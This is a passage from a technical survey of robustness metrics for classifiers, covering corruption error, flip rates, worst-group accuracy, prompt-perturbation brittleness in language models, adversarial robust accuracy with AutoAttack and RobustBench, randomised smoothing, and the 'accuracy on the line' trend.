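|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 24% | 30, 40, 50, 60, 70% | 63% | 73% |
| Model B | 40% | 45, 55, 60, 65, 75% | 76% | 56% |

Model B has the better relative score because its error rises by 20 points on average, compared with 26 for A. But A makes fewer mistakes at every level, so it is the better choice for classifying corrupted images. In the extreme case, a program that guesses at random among 1,000 classes is wrong 99.9% of the time on both clean and corrupted images, so its relative mCE is a perfect 0% even though its mCE is about 129%.

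Relative scores can also become very large when the baseline's accuracy hardly drops. JPEG compression raises AlexNet's error by only 17 points, so the formula divides by a small number. SqueezeNet's relative corruption error for JPEG is 229%, and including JPEG raises its relative mCE from about 110% to 118%.

### From AlexNet to current models

The 2019 paper used both scores to ask whether years of progress on clean images had also made networks more robust.

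| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9% | 122.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2% | 88.6% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2% | 80.1% |

The mCE fell by almost a quarter from AlexNet to ResNet-50, but the relative mCE rose slightly. The paper concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed. Corrupting the images lowered AlexNet's accuracy by about 35 points and ResNet-50's by about 37. ResNet-50 still classified nearly twice as many corrupted images correctly (39% against 21%) because its clean accuracy was much higher.

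That conclusion didn't hold for every network of the time. ResNeXt-50 was only one point more accurate than ResNet-50 on clean images, but it did much better on both corruption scores.

Newer models score much better. *DINOv3* (2025) introduces the image model of that name and compares it with other large models. For each model, the researchers trained only a simple final classifier on ImageNet and left the rest unchanged.

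| Model | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 19.6 |
| PEcore | 89.3% | 22.7 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 24.1 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 30.0 |

ResNet-50 has a plain average error of 61% and an mCE of 76.7%, so the improvement is large by either measure. Clean accuracy is a poor predictor of how the models in this group rank on corrupted images. SigLIP 2 is 1.8 points more accurate than DINOv2 on clean images but scores clearly worse on corrupted ones.

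Part of this progress may come from familiarity with the corruptions. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also report less optimistic results in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*. The six large models they tested, from OpenAI and Meta, were generally not robust to nine kinds of everyday edit, such as compression and changes in brightness. Their scores measure how far an edit moves the embedding, the list of numbers a model uses to represent an image. A moved embedding doesn't always change the predicted label, but the edits also lowered classification accuracy.

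### Flip probability and the mean flip rate

A user who films an object with a phone may care whether the predicted label stays the same from one moment to the next. ImageNet-P tests this with its sequences of slightly altered frames. For m sequences of n frames each, the flip probability under perturbation p is

FP_p = (number of adjacent frames with different predicted labels) / (m(n − 1)).

For the two noise perturbations, the tester compares each later frame with the clean first frame instead. Dividing a classifier's flip probability by AlexNet's gives its flip rate, and averaging over the ten perturbations gives the mean flip rate (mFR). For example, when the picture gradually changes in size, ResNet-18's prediction changes in 15.6% of pairs of adjacent frames and AlexNet's in 23.5%, so ResNet-18's flip rate is 66%.

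ResNet-50 has an mFR of 58.0%, so its predictions are much more stable than AlexNet's, even though its relative mCE is slightly worse. Stability under tiny changes evidently doesn't guarantee accuracy under heavy corruption, or vice versa.

The flip probability depends on how often the label changes, not on how long it stays wrong. Suppose a classifier correctly labels a cat in the first 16 frames of a 31-frame sequence, then labels it "dog" in the other 15. It has one flip in 30 chances, or 3.3%, although almost half of its predictions are wrong. If it labels the cat "dog" in only one frame in the middle, it makes one mistake but has two flips, so its score is worse.

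Flips can become rarer as accuracy falls. In tests by Mitra and colleagues, gradual perturbations reduced the cascade's accuracy on the ten-class images from 92% to between 80% and 85%. Its flip rate also fell, by 9% under noise and 67% under weather effects. The small network was passing fewer images to the larger, more accurate one, so the cascade's answers changed less often but were wrong more often. A flip rate is therefore hard to interpret without the accuracy on the same frames.

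Some applications show users the five most likely labels. For these, the 2019 paper adds a top-5 distance, which measures how much the order of those five labels changes between frames. Top-5 distance does not always improve when flip rate does. Adding batch normalization, a common training technique, to VGG-19 slightly improved its mean flip rate but worsened its mean top-5 distance.

### Accuracy on the worst neighbouring frame

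Real video also contains small changes that nobody programmed. Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, took one frame from each of 3,139 videos, plus up to ten frames before it and ten after, about 0.3 seconds each way. Four people reviewed 71,660 pairs of frames, discarded those with a wrong label or a visible change, such as fast motion or blur, and kept about 81%.

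The score counts a video as correct only if the classifier is right on every frame in the set. If N(i) is the set of frames similar to frame i, then

worst-frame accuracy = (1/n) × Σ_i min over b in N(i) of 1[prediction for b is correct],

where 1[…] is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. Replacing N(i) with all images within a fixed distance of the original gives robust accuracy, the usual score for worst-case perturbations.

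| Classifier, after training on similar video | Video collection | Original frame | Worst frame | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-Vid | 80.8% | 65.7% | 15.1 points |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet-Vid | 84.8% | 70.2% | 14.6 points |
| ResNet-50 | YouTube-BB | 91.4% | 82.0% | 9.4 points |
| ResNet-152 | YouTube-BB | 92.9% | 84.7% | 8.2 points |

Across 45 classifiers, the median drop was 16 points on the first collection and 10 on the second. Training on images with artificial noise, blur or compression did not substantially reduce the drop, which suggests that video compression was not the main cause. Leaving out the human review would have made the drops for a ResNet-152 only 1.8 and 1.1 points larger.

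This score is appropriate when one wrong frame is enough to cause harm, but it exaggerates how often a classifier errs. If a classifier is right on 99% of frames and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets 20 frames all right is 0.99^20, or about 82%. Real errors on neighbouring frames tend to occur together, which makes the effect smaller, but adding frames to a set still can't raise the score. An earlier study of YouTube-BB found that the best classifiers lost only about 3% on nearby frames. It used a less strict score, so its result doesn't contradict the larger drops.

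### Worst-group accuracy

The inputs in a test set often fall into groups, such as hospitals, regions or users. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any of them:

worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of accuracy_g.

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with natural shifts, uses worst-group accuracy where the same groups occur in training and testing but in different proportions. In one dataset, a classifier must sort satellite photographs by land use. In the paper's example, accuracy is 55.3% in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa, so the worst-region accuracy is 32.8%. An average dominated by the Americas would largely hide the low accuracy in Africa.

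Worst-group accuracy is also a lower bound on overall accuracy if only the mix of groups changes, because overall accuracy is a weighted average of the group accuracies. The bound may not hold if new groups appear or the data within a group change. When the test data come from places absent in training, such as a new hospital, Koh and colleagues typically use average performance instead.

Small groups make the score unreliable. Suppose a classifier is 80% accurate in each of 20 groups, and the tester has 25 inputs from each. By chance alone, the lowest of the 20 measured accuracies will be about 64% on average. The tester would report a weak group where none exists, and adding more small groups would make that group look even weaker.

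*Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) runs into this problem with the WILDS dataset of wildlife photographs, where some camera locations have only a handful of images. It instead averages accuracy over locations with at least 50 images, counting each location equally. For the satellite photographs it keeps worst-region accuracy but, like WILDS itself, leaves out a region labelled "Other". Such exclusions are reasonable, but the resulting score no longer covers every group, and it also misses any group that nobody recorded.

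### Typing errors, rephrasing and format changes

Language models can act as classifiers if the prompt lists the possible labels. Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, asked 41 models to sort requests to a voice assistant into 60 kinds, such as setting an alarm. They then altered the same 500 requests in four ways. For the 28 models with a clean accuracy above 30%, the results were:

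| Change | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Typing errors | 1.3 to 25.9 points in the cases reported |
| Swapping neighbouring words | 2.2 points on average, at most 6.4 |
| Removing punctuation | −0.2 points on average, at most 0.8 |
| Converting to lower case | 0.0 points for every model |

An exact zero for all 28 models is suspicious. Requests that were already in lower case would produce this result, so testers should record how many inputs a perturbation changed.

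Scores that measure only decline can also mislead when the perturbation is typing errors. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest clean accuracy, 71.8%, and lost 11.7 points. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost only 1.3 points, and Ganesh and colleagues recommend it for text with many typing errors. But it started at 62.4%, so its accuracy on the mistyped requests was 61.1%, compared with 60.1% for Qwen2-7B-Instruct. With 500 requests and one random set of errors, a one-point difference is too small to justify choosing one model over the other.

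Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested a wider range of changes on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Padding means adding characters such as quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt, and added context includes personas and emotional phrases. The figures are drops in percentage points:

| Model | Typing errors and other word-level changes | Padding | Added context | Rephrasing |
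|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Each figure comes from the most damaging change of its kind, averaged over the six question sets, so a typical change does less harm. Typing errors alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on MMLU, one of the six, by about 2%. The small effect of rephrasing may also be misleading, because the language model GPT-4o wrote the new versions. Its wording may be more standard, and therefore easier, than a hurried person's.

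A single change altered the order of six open-weight models in 63% of cases, but a swap between two nearly equal models was enough to count. The rank correlations, which are more informative, were 0.63 to 0.67 for added quotation marks and blank lines, and 0.87 to 0.91 for split words and extra spaces around punctuation. Some formatting changes therefore seriously disrupt comparisons between models.

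Romanou and colleagues also compute a brittleness score. If a model answers question i correctly in a share p_i of its versions, and the average of these shares is p, then for one set of questions

brittleness = average of p_i(1 − p_i) / (p(1 − p)).

Brittleness is the variation in correctness between versions of the same question, divided by the total variation in correctness. It was around one half for most of the open-weight models and above a quarter for the commercial ones. Because it is a ratio, it can make a very accurate model look bad. For example, a model that gets 98% of questions right in every version, and is right half the time on the other 2%, has a brittleness of 0.005/0.0099, or 51%. A model that gets 50% right in every version and 30% wrong in every version, and is right half the time on the remaining 20%, is unstable on ten times as many questions, but its brittleness is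 only 0.05/0.24, or 21%.

The effect of typing errors also depends on the task. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) tested several languages at error rates of up to 70%. When classifying how two sentences are logically related, Qwen models lost almost no accuracy at a 10% error rate. On multi-step mathematics questions, their accuracy fell from about 40% to 27% at the highest error rate.

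### What averaging hides

One type of corruption can determine which model ranks first. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) tests video models on six corruptions and reports retention, which is accuracy on corrupted clips divided by clean accuracy.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Retention, all six | Retention without elastic distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 79.2% | 0.872 | 0.972 |
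| V-JEPA 1 | 64.3% | 0.874 | 0.931 |

The paper treats elastic distortion, which stretches and bends parts of the picture, as an outlier that lowers every model's accuracy, and the strongest models' most because they start highest. But if all six corruptions count equally, these figures imply that V-JEPA 2.1 classified about 29% of the elastically distorted clips correctly and V-JEPA 1 about 38%, so the newer model also had lower absolute accuracy on those clips. Leaving the distortion out gives a tidier ranking but hides a weakness that would matter to anyone whose videos are distorted this way.

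An average can also hide a benefit. In the 2019 paper, removing noise from images before classifying them worsened ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7% to 82.1%. The filter helped with noise, but noise accounts for only three of the 15 corruptions, and the filter slightly blurred images that had other problems. It might still be a good choice for a camera whose only fault is noise.

Averages over single perturbations also don't measure accuracy when several perturbations occur together. Romanou and colleagues tested the model Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions to which they had applied pairs of changes. Some pairs reduced accuracy by as much as 45%, far more than either change alone, and the order of the changes affected the result. Similarly, a photograph taken from a moving car on a rainy evening may be dark, blurred and noisy at once. ImageNet-C tests such effects almost entirely one at a time, so no weighting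 of its 75 results gives a reliable estimate of accuracy on such photographs.

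## Accuracy under worst-case perturbations

Average scores on random corruptions don't measure safety against someone who searches for a classifier's errors. The usual score for that is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a classifier gets right under every change in a stated set. The formula has the same form as the one for worst-frame accuracy, with a set S(x) of all the allowed versions of an input x, including x itself, in place of the neighbouring frames:

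robust accuracy = (1/n) × Σ_i min over x′ in S(x_i) of 1[prediction for x′ is y_i],

where y_i is the label of the original input. The score therefore makes sense only if no allowed change alters the correct label.

### How large a change to allow

Researchers usually define the set of allowed perturbations by limiting the size of each change. A digital image is a list of numbers, one for each of three colours at each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255. Under an "ℓ∞ limit of 8/255", an attacker may change every number, but each by at most 8 steps, or about 3% of the scale. An ℓ2 limit instead restricts the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If the values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 allows the attacker to change one number by half the scale, or all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by about 2.3 steps each on the original scale.

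Robust accuracy cannot be interpreted without the limit on perturbation size, because it equals clean accuracy at a limit of zero and can only stay the same or fall as the limit grows.

### Attacks give upper bounds and proofs give lower bounds

Testers can't try every allowed version of an image, so they estimate robust accuracy using an upper and a lower bound. Suppose a classifier correctly classifies 900 of 1,000 clean inputs.

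| Test | Result | Inputs still right | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak attack | Breaks 400 | 500 | At most 50% | 400/900 = 44% |
| Stronger attack | Breaks 600 | 300 | At most 30% | 600/900 = 67% |
| Mathematical proof | Covers 200 | At least 200 | At least 20% | – |

If an attack finds an altered version of an input that fools the classifier, that input is not robust. If the attack fails, the input may be robust, or the search may have missed something. Any attack therefore gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. The share of inputs for which someone has proved that no allowed change alters a correct prediction gives a lower bound. Here the true figure lies between 20% and 30%, and the gap comes from the 100 inputs that nobody has either broken or proved robust.

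Combining several attacks gives a tighter bound on robust accuracy than the best attack alone. If the weak attack broke 20 inputs that the stronger one missed, the two together broke 620, so robust accuracy is at most 28%.

The attack success rate counts only inputs that the classifier got right before the attack, so it can make a bad classifier look good. Suppose another classifier gets 500 of 1,000 clean inputs right, and the stronger attack makes it misclassify 250 of those 500. The success rate is 50%, lower than the first classifier's 67%, but the second classifier gets only 25% of all inputs right under attack, compared with 30% for the first.

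### The two parts of robust error

An input can count against robust accuracy because the classifier gets it wrong already, or because it gets it right but an allowed change alters the prediction. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, write this as

robust error = clean error + boundary error.

Boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly but would label differently after some perturbation within the limit. In the case above, clean error is 10% and boundary error is between 60% and 70%.

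Zhang and colleagues based a training method, TRADES, on this split. TRADES penalises a network for wrong answers on clean images and, separately, for any difference between the network's outputs on an image and on the worst nearby version of it. The developer sets the weight of the second penalty. TRADES is a form of adversarial training, in which developers search for worst-case perturbations during training and teach the network to withstand them.

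### Why early defences looked better than they were

Most attacks on a neural network use gradients to find the small change to the pixels that would increase the network's error fastest, make that change, and repeat. This search can fail even when the network misclassifies a nearby input, which makes the network look robust when it isn't.

For example, a developer could multiply all of a network's output scores by a large constant. The label with the highest score stays the same, so the network is as robust as before. But its confidence is now so close to 100% that the computed slope rounds to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 model, where the slope was zero for almost every pixel value. A standard attack had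 little effect until they scaled the scores back down.

Poor attack settings and reliance on a single kind of attack also weakened robustness tests. Croce and Hein therefore combined four attacks, one of which doesn't use gradients, into AutoAttack, which needs no manual tuning. They ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers, and in all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper. For 13 models, the accuracy was more than 10 percentage points lower.

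Even AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimum test for new defences. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, uses it to rank published models on a public leaderboard. The leaderboard generally accepts only models that have non-zero gradients with respect to their inputs, produce deterministic outputs, and don't run an optimisation for each input. Defences that break these rules often make adversarial inputs harder to find without making the model much more robust. The leaderboard also accepts results from attacks tailored to a particular model, and ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found.

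An attack tailored to a model can still lower its accuracy further than AutoAttack does. MeanSparse is a modification that developers add to a network after adversarial training. On RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard, a MeanSparse model has a robust accuracy of 44.78% under AutoAttack but 42.25% under a tailored attack, which moves it from first place to second. On CIFAR-10, the figure for another MeanSparse model fell from 75.28% to 73.10%.

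### The leading figures

These are the most robust models on RobustBench in 2026:

| Images and limit | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

Ordinary models on the same leaderboard have a clean accuracy of 94.78% on CIFAR-10 and 76.52% on ImageNet, but their robust accuracy is 0.00% on both because an attacker can change every correct prediction. The leading CIFAR-10 model under the 8/255 limit has a clean error of 6.3% and a boundary error of at least 20.0%, so most of its errors under attack come from correct predictions that an attacker can change.

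Small differences in rank mean little. The top two ImageNet models are 0.12 percentage points apart, or six images if the test uses 5,000, as in RobustBench's sample command. The leaderboard may also lag behind research. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the newest model listed there dates from 2024.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured how robustness on CIFAR-10 grows with network size and the quantity and quality of training images, then trained the leading model. Extrapolating from these measurements, they predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. They estimate that reaching human performance with existing methods would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the AI chips of the time.

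Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 then tried to label the 2,629 attacked images that the team's model got wrong. The team judged that 727 of these images no longer fitted their original label. Some had become unrecognisable, while others clearly showed something else, such as a horse that now looked like a different animal.

Without the 727 images, the model's robust accuracy is 79.5%. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because the team looked for unsuitable images only among the model's mistakes. The estimate that people would correctly label about 90% of all the attacked images assumes they would correctly label every image that the model did. Still, the study gives good reason to doubt that a limit of 8/255 always preserves the label on images this small.

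### Proofs by randomised smoothing

Certified accuracy is the share of inputs for which a classifier is right and a proof shows that no change within the limit can alter its prediction. For large networks, a direct proof is often too expensive. Randomised smoothing avoids this by building a new classifier out of the old one's votes:

1. Choose a noise level σ, the standard deviation of the random noise to add to each pixel value.
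2. Make many noisy copies of the input, say 100,000, and classify each one.
3. Output the label that comes up most often. This vote is the smoothed classifier.
4. Compute a lower confidence limit p for the share of all possible noisy copies that would get this label.
5. If p is above one half, the smoothed classifier's prediction can't change within an ℓ2 distance of

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

6. Count the input towards certified accuracy at a given limit if the label is right and R is at least as large as that limit.

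A share p of a normal distribution lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above the mean, so Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 for 90% and 2.33 for 99%. The method works because two nearby images produce almost the same range of noisy copies. If 99% of the copies of one image get the label "cat", most copies of a nearby image must get it too. R is the distance at which, in the worst case, the share could fall to one half.

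The table shows an invented result for 1,000 inputs with σ = 0.25. For the 250 inputs not in the table, the smoothed classifier was wrong or it was uncertain whether any label had a majority.

| Lower limit p on the vote | Inputs, correctly labelled | Distance R |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 300 | 0.77 |
| 99% | 200 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 150 | 0.32 |
| 60% | 100 | 0.06 |

Certified accuracy is 65% at a limit of 0.25, 50% at 0.5, 30% at 0.75 and zero at 1.0. The zero is partly due to the method, because even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, p is only about 99.993% at 99.9% confidence, so R can't exceed 3.81 × 0.25 = 0.95. Adding more noise raises this maximum but also hides detail, so the smoothed classifier usually gets fewer images right.

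The proof applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network, so an attack on the original and a proof for the smoothed version don't give upper and lower bounds on the same worst-case accuracy. Each guarantee also has a small chance of being wrong, 0.1% in this example, because it is based on a random sample of copies.

Certified figures are often for ℓ2 limits, which makes them hard to compare with ℓ∞ results. RobustBench's usual ℓ∞ limit allows all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image to change by up to 8/255, which gives an ℓ2 distance of up to 1.74. To cover that limit, R in the formula above would have to be at least 1.74. Croce and Hein judged in 2020 that provable defences, including smoothing, could not yet compete with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 when the allowed changes were large.

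### Errors in random noise

A classifier's errors under random noise and its errors under worst-case perturbations are closely connected, as Ford and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019).

Suppose the boundary between right and wrong predictions is flat near a photograph, at an ℓ2 distance d. Random noise with standard deviation σ carries the photograph across the boundary with probability

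error rate in noise = Φ(−d/σ),

where Φ is the share of a normal distribution below a given value. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, d is 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23. A typical noise pattern of this strength on a 224 × 224 colour photograph has a length of about 39. The nearest error is therefore about 170 times closer than the noise pattern is long, but noise rarely reaches it because almost all of its length points in irrelevant directions.

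So an attacker needs only a tiny change even if noise causes few errors. To double the distance to the boundary, a developer would have to reduce the error rate under random noise from 1% to about two in a million. At a distance of 1.74, the error rate would be less than one in 10^60, so no test with such noise could confirm that the boundary is that far away. Real boundaries are not exactly flat, so these figures are only a rough guide.

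One model on RobustBench classifies 92.8% of corrupted CIFAR-10 images correctly, but *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports its robust accuracy as 1.0%.

Adversarial training doesn't help with every corruption either. In an example by Croce and colleagues, an ordinary model correctly classified 74.4% of CIFAR-10 images in the heaviest fog, compared with between 22.0% and 38.8% for three adversarially trained models. Adversarial training does improve accuracy averaged over all types of corruption, but a developer who expects fog should still test on foggy images.

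### Robust accuracy on shifted data

The leading robust accuracies are measured on test images that resemble the training images. *OODRobustBench* measures robust accuracy when the images shift and an attacker then perturbs them. It evaluates 706 models on newly collected or differently styled images and on the 15 standard corruptions, weighting the two groups equally. On average, robust accuracy fell by 18 points for CIFAR-10 models with an ℓ∞ limit, by 20 for CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 limit, and by 27 for ImageNet.

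Here are two of the CIFAR-10 models:

| | Clean accuracy, original images | Accuracy on shifted images, no attack | Robust accuracy, original images | Robust accuracy, shifted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leading model from 2023 | 93.3% | 76.0% | 70.8% | 44.5% |
| A less robust model from 2020 | 83.3% | 65.0% | 43.3% | 25.4% |

The 2023 model's robust accuracy fell by more points (26 against 18) but by a slightly smaller proportion. It was still clearly better on shifted images, although its lead shrank from 27 points to 19.

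Models with higher robust accuracy on the original images are usually also more robust on shifted ones, but there are exceptions. One model lost 46 points of robust accuracy when the images contained Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9. Li, Wang and colleagues predict from the overall trend that existing training methods can reach at most 43% robust accuracy on shifted ImageNet images.

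Attackers can also change the kind of attack. The leading model's robust accuracy averaged only 35.8% over six attacks it wasn't trained against, such as larger changes, recolouring and slight warping. Another model scored just 53.8% under the usual attack but averaged 46.2% under these six. A high rank on RobustBench is therefore weak evidence that a model will withstand an attacker who ignores the leaderboard's limits.

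Adversarial training may even make a classifier depend more on accidental cues, like the grey scanner margin on the invoices. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, studied this with theory and artificial data containing one genuine feature and one accidental cue. Training on perturbed data could increase reliance on the cue when the cue was easier to learn than the genuine feature. But with ℓ∞ perturbations, training often reduced that reliance when the cue was only moderately linked to the label, and could also reduce it when the link was very strong if the genuine feature was easier to learn. These results may not carry over to photographs, where it is much harder to tell which features are easy to learn.

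### Does robustness cost clean accuracy?

So far, it usually has. Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with that of ordinary models:

| Images and limit | Average loss against the same architecture | Average loss against the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 7.9 points | 12.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 4.0 points | 7.7 points |
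| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 14.0 points | 29.5 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 8.5 points | 17.9 points |

The middle column better measures how much adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, because the last column also includes the effect of a weaker architecture. The middle column covers only the 90 models for which Bunzel found an ordinary model with exactly the same architecture. Even for these models, the baselines come from different sources. For the common network WideResNet-28-10, Bunzel uses a clean accuracy of 96.0% on CIFAR-10, while RobustBench's own ordinary version scores 94.8%.

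Researchers disagree about whether the loss is unavoidable. Zhang and colleagues give a simple example in which it is. They divide a line into stripes, each as wide as the attacker's limit, and label the stripes alternately negative and positive. A classifier that labels every point correctly has no clean error, but the attacker can move any point into the next stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that labels every point positive has a clean error of 50% and a robust error of 50%.

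In this example, however, the attacker's move changes the correct label, so the perfect classifier makes no errors by the error-region definition. If allowed changes never altered the correct label, a classifier that labelled every possible image correctly would have perfect clean and robust accuracy. Any conflict between the two would then come from limited data, network size or training methods, and improving these might remove it. The unrecognisable images that Bartoldson and colleagues found suggest that some of the conflict on CIFAR-10 comes from the test itself, but these images make up only about 7% of the test.

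Results on RobustBench are also evidence against a fixed trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. The TRADES model from 2019 has a clean accuracy of 84.9% and a robust accuracy of 53.1%, and the leading model from 2024 is 9 points higher on clean accuracy and 21 points higher on robust accuracy. One model that combines an ordinary network with a robust one reaches 95.2% clean accuracy, more than RobustBench's ordinary model, and 69.7% robust accuracy. Its robust accuracy is still 4 points below the leading model's, and its clean accuracy is below the 99.5% that the best ordinary CIFAR-10 models reach. The trade-off is therefore real for the available methods, but nobody has shown that it is unavoidable for photographs.

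Some researchers measure progress by averaging clean and robust accuracy, as *Robust Alignment* (2026) does. On CIFAR-100, one of the methods it compares has a clean accuracy of 52.1% and a robust accuracy of 24.3%, which average 38.2%. An ordinary network of the same type has a clean accuracy of 72.9%, according to Bunzel's figures. Even if an attacker could make that network misclassify every image, reducing its robust accuracy to zero, its average would be 36.5%, nearly as high.

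Whether the cost is worth paying depends on how often attacks occur. If a share a of inputs comes from an attacker who always finds a damaging change when one exists, then

expected accuracy = (1 − a) × clean accuracy + a × robust accuracy.

On CIFAR-10, the leading robust model has higher overall accuracy than RobustBench's ordinary model once about 1.5% of inputs are attacks. For it to overtake an ordinary model with 99.5% clean accuracy and no robustness, about 7% of inputs would have to be attacks. These thresholds apply when all errors are equally harmful. If a successful attack does more harm than an ordinary mistake, the robust model is the better choice at a lower share of attacks.

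## Using clean accuracy to compare models under shift

People choosing a classifier can usually look up its clean accuracy, but seldom its accuracy on inputs like their own. They can still choose by clean accuracy if the models that score higher on clean data also score higher on shifted data, even though some accuracy is lost. This works very well on many image datasets. On others, clean accuracy doesn't predict which model will do better on shifted data, and on a few, the model with the higher clean score tends to do worse.

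### The linear trend

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained and tested more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. They plotted each model's shifted accuracy against its clean accuracy. For many shifts, the points fell close to a straight line once both accuracies were on the probit scale.

The probit of an accuracy p is Φ⁻¹(p), the same function that appears in the formula for randomised smoothing. It is 0 for 50%, 1 for 84% and 2 for 97.7%, so it stretches the top of the scale, where each further point is harder to gain. Three models from the CIFAR-10 replication illustrate why this helps:

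| Model | Clean | New test set | Loss in points | Loss in probits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method older than modern neural networks | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 1.063 − 0.616 = 0.447 |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 | 1.739 − 1.265 = 0.474 |
| Best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 2.144 − 1.695 = 0.449 |

The oldest model lost over four times as many percentage points of accuracy as the best one, but on the probit scale all three lost about the same amount. A line through the first and last models predicts 90.2% for the wide ResNet, half a point above its actual accuracy.

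R² is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that such a line accounts for. The last column below converts R² into a typical distance from the line, assuming the models' shifted accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points. The conversion, 10 × √(1 − R²), is approximate because the fits use the probit scale.

| Shift | Models | R² | Typical distance from the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet to its replication, ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 | 0.6 points |
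| CIFAR-10 to its replication | 1,060 | 0.995 | 0.7 points |
| CIFAR-10 to foggy copies | 790 | 0.990 | 1.0 points |
| Satellite photographs to later years | 162 | 0.984 | 1.3 points |
| Wildlife photographs to new cameras, models first trained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 | 3.4 points |
| The same, models trained only on wildlife | 63 | 0.536 | 6.8 points |
| CIFAR-10 to copies with Gaussian noise | – | 0.44 | 7.5 points |

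Even on ImageNet-V2, two models half a point apart in clean accuracy can easily rank in the opposite order. The trend between clean and shifted accuracy is good for telling a weak model from a strong one, but it can't show which of two models with similar clean accuracy will do better under shift.

Accuracy can also fall under shift when R² is high. A high R² means only that the points are close to some line, and on ImageNet-V2 that line is well below the diagonal where clean and shifted accuracy are equal. The model with the best original score lost 10.7 points there. No one could have calculated the size of that loss from clean data alone. Fitting the line requires labelled shifted data and several models, although agreement between models sometimes follows a similar line and can be measured without labels.

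Training for longer, changing a model's settings or adding more data from the same source raised shifted accuracy, but only by as much as the gain in clean accuracy would predict, so models stayed on the line. On CIFAR-10 this held for training sets from 1% to 80% of the full size.

### Why the points form a line

Miller and colleagues offer a simplified explanation. Suppose two equally common classes form round, normally distributed clouds of points in d dimensions, centred at μ and −μ, with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ then satisfies

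Φ⁻¹(clean accuracy) = θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖).

Now let the shift multiply μ by α and σ by γ, and also move the centres a distance β in a random direction Δ (one centre by +βΔ, the other by −βΔ). Substituting the new values gives

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(clean accuracy) + β θ·Δ / (γσ‖θ‖).

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any particular θ, so the last term is nearly zero. This leaves a straight line with slope α/γ. If the slope is 0.7, a model with 95% clean accuracy gets 87.5% on shifted data, and one with 80% gets 72.2%.

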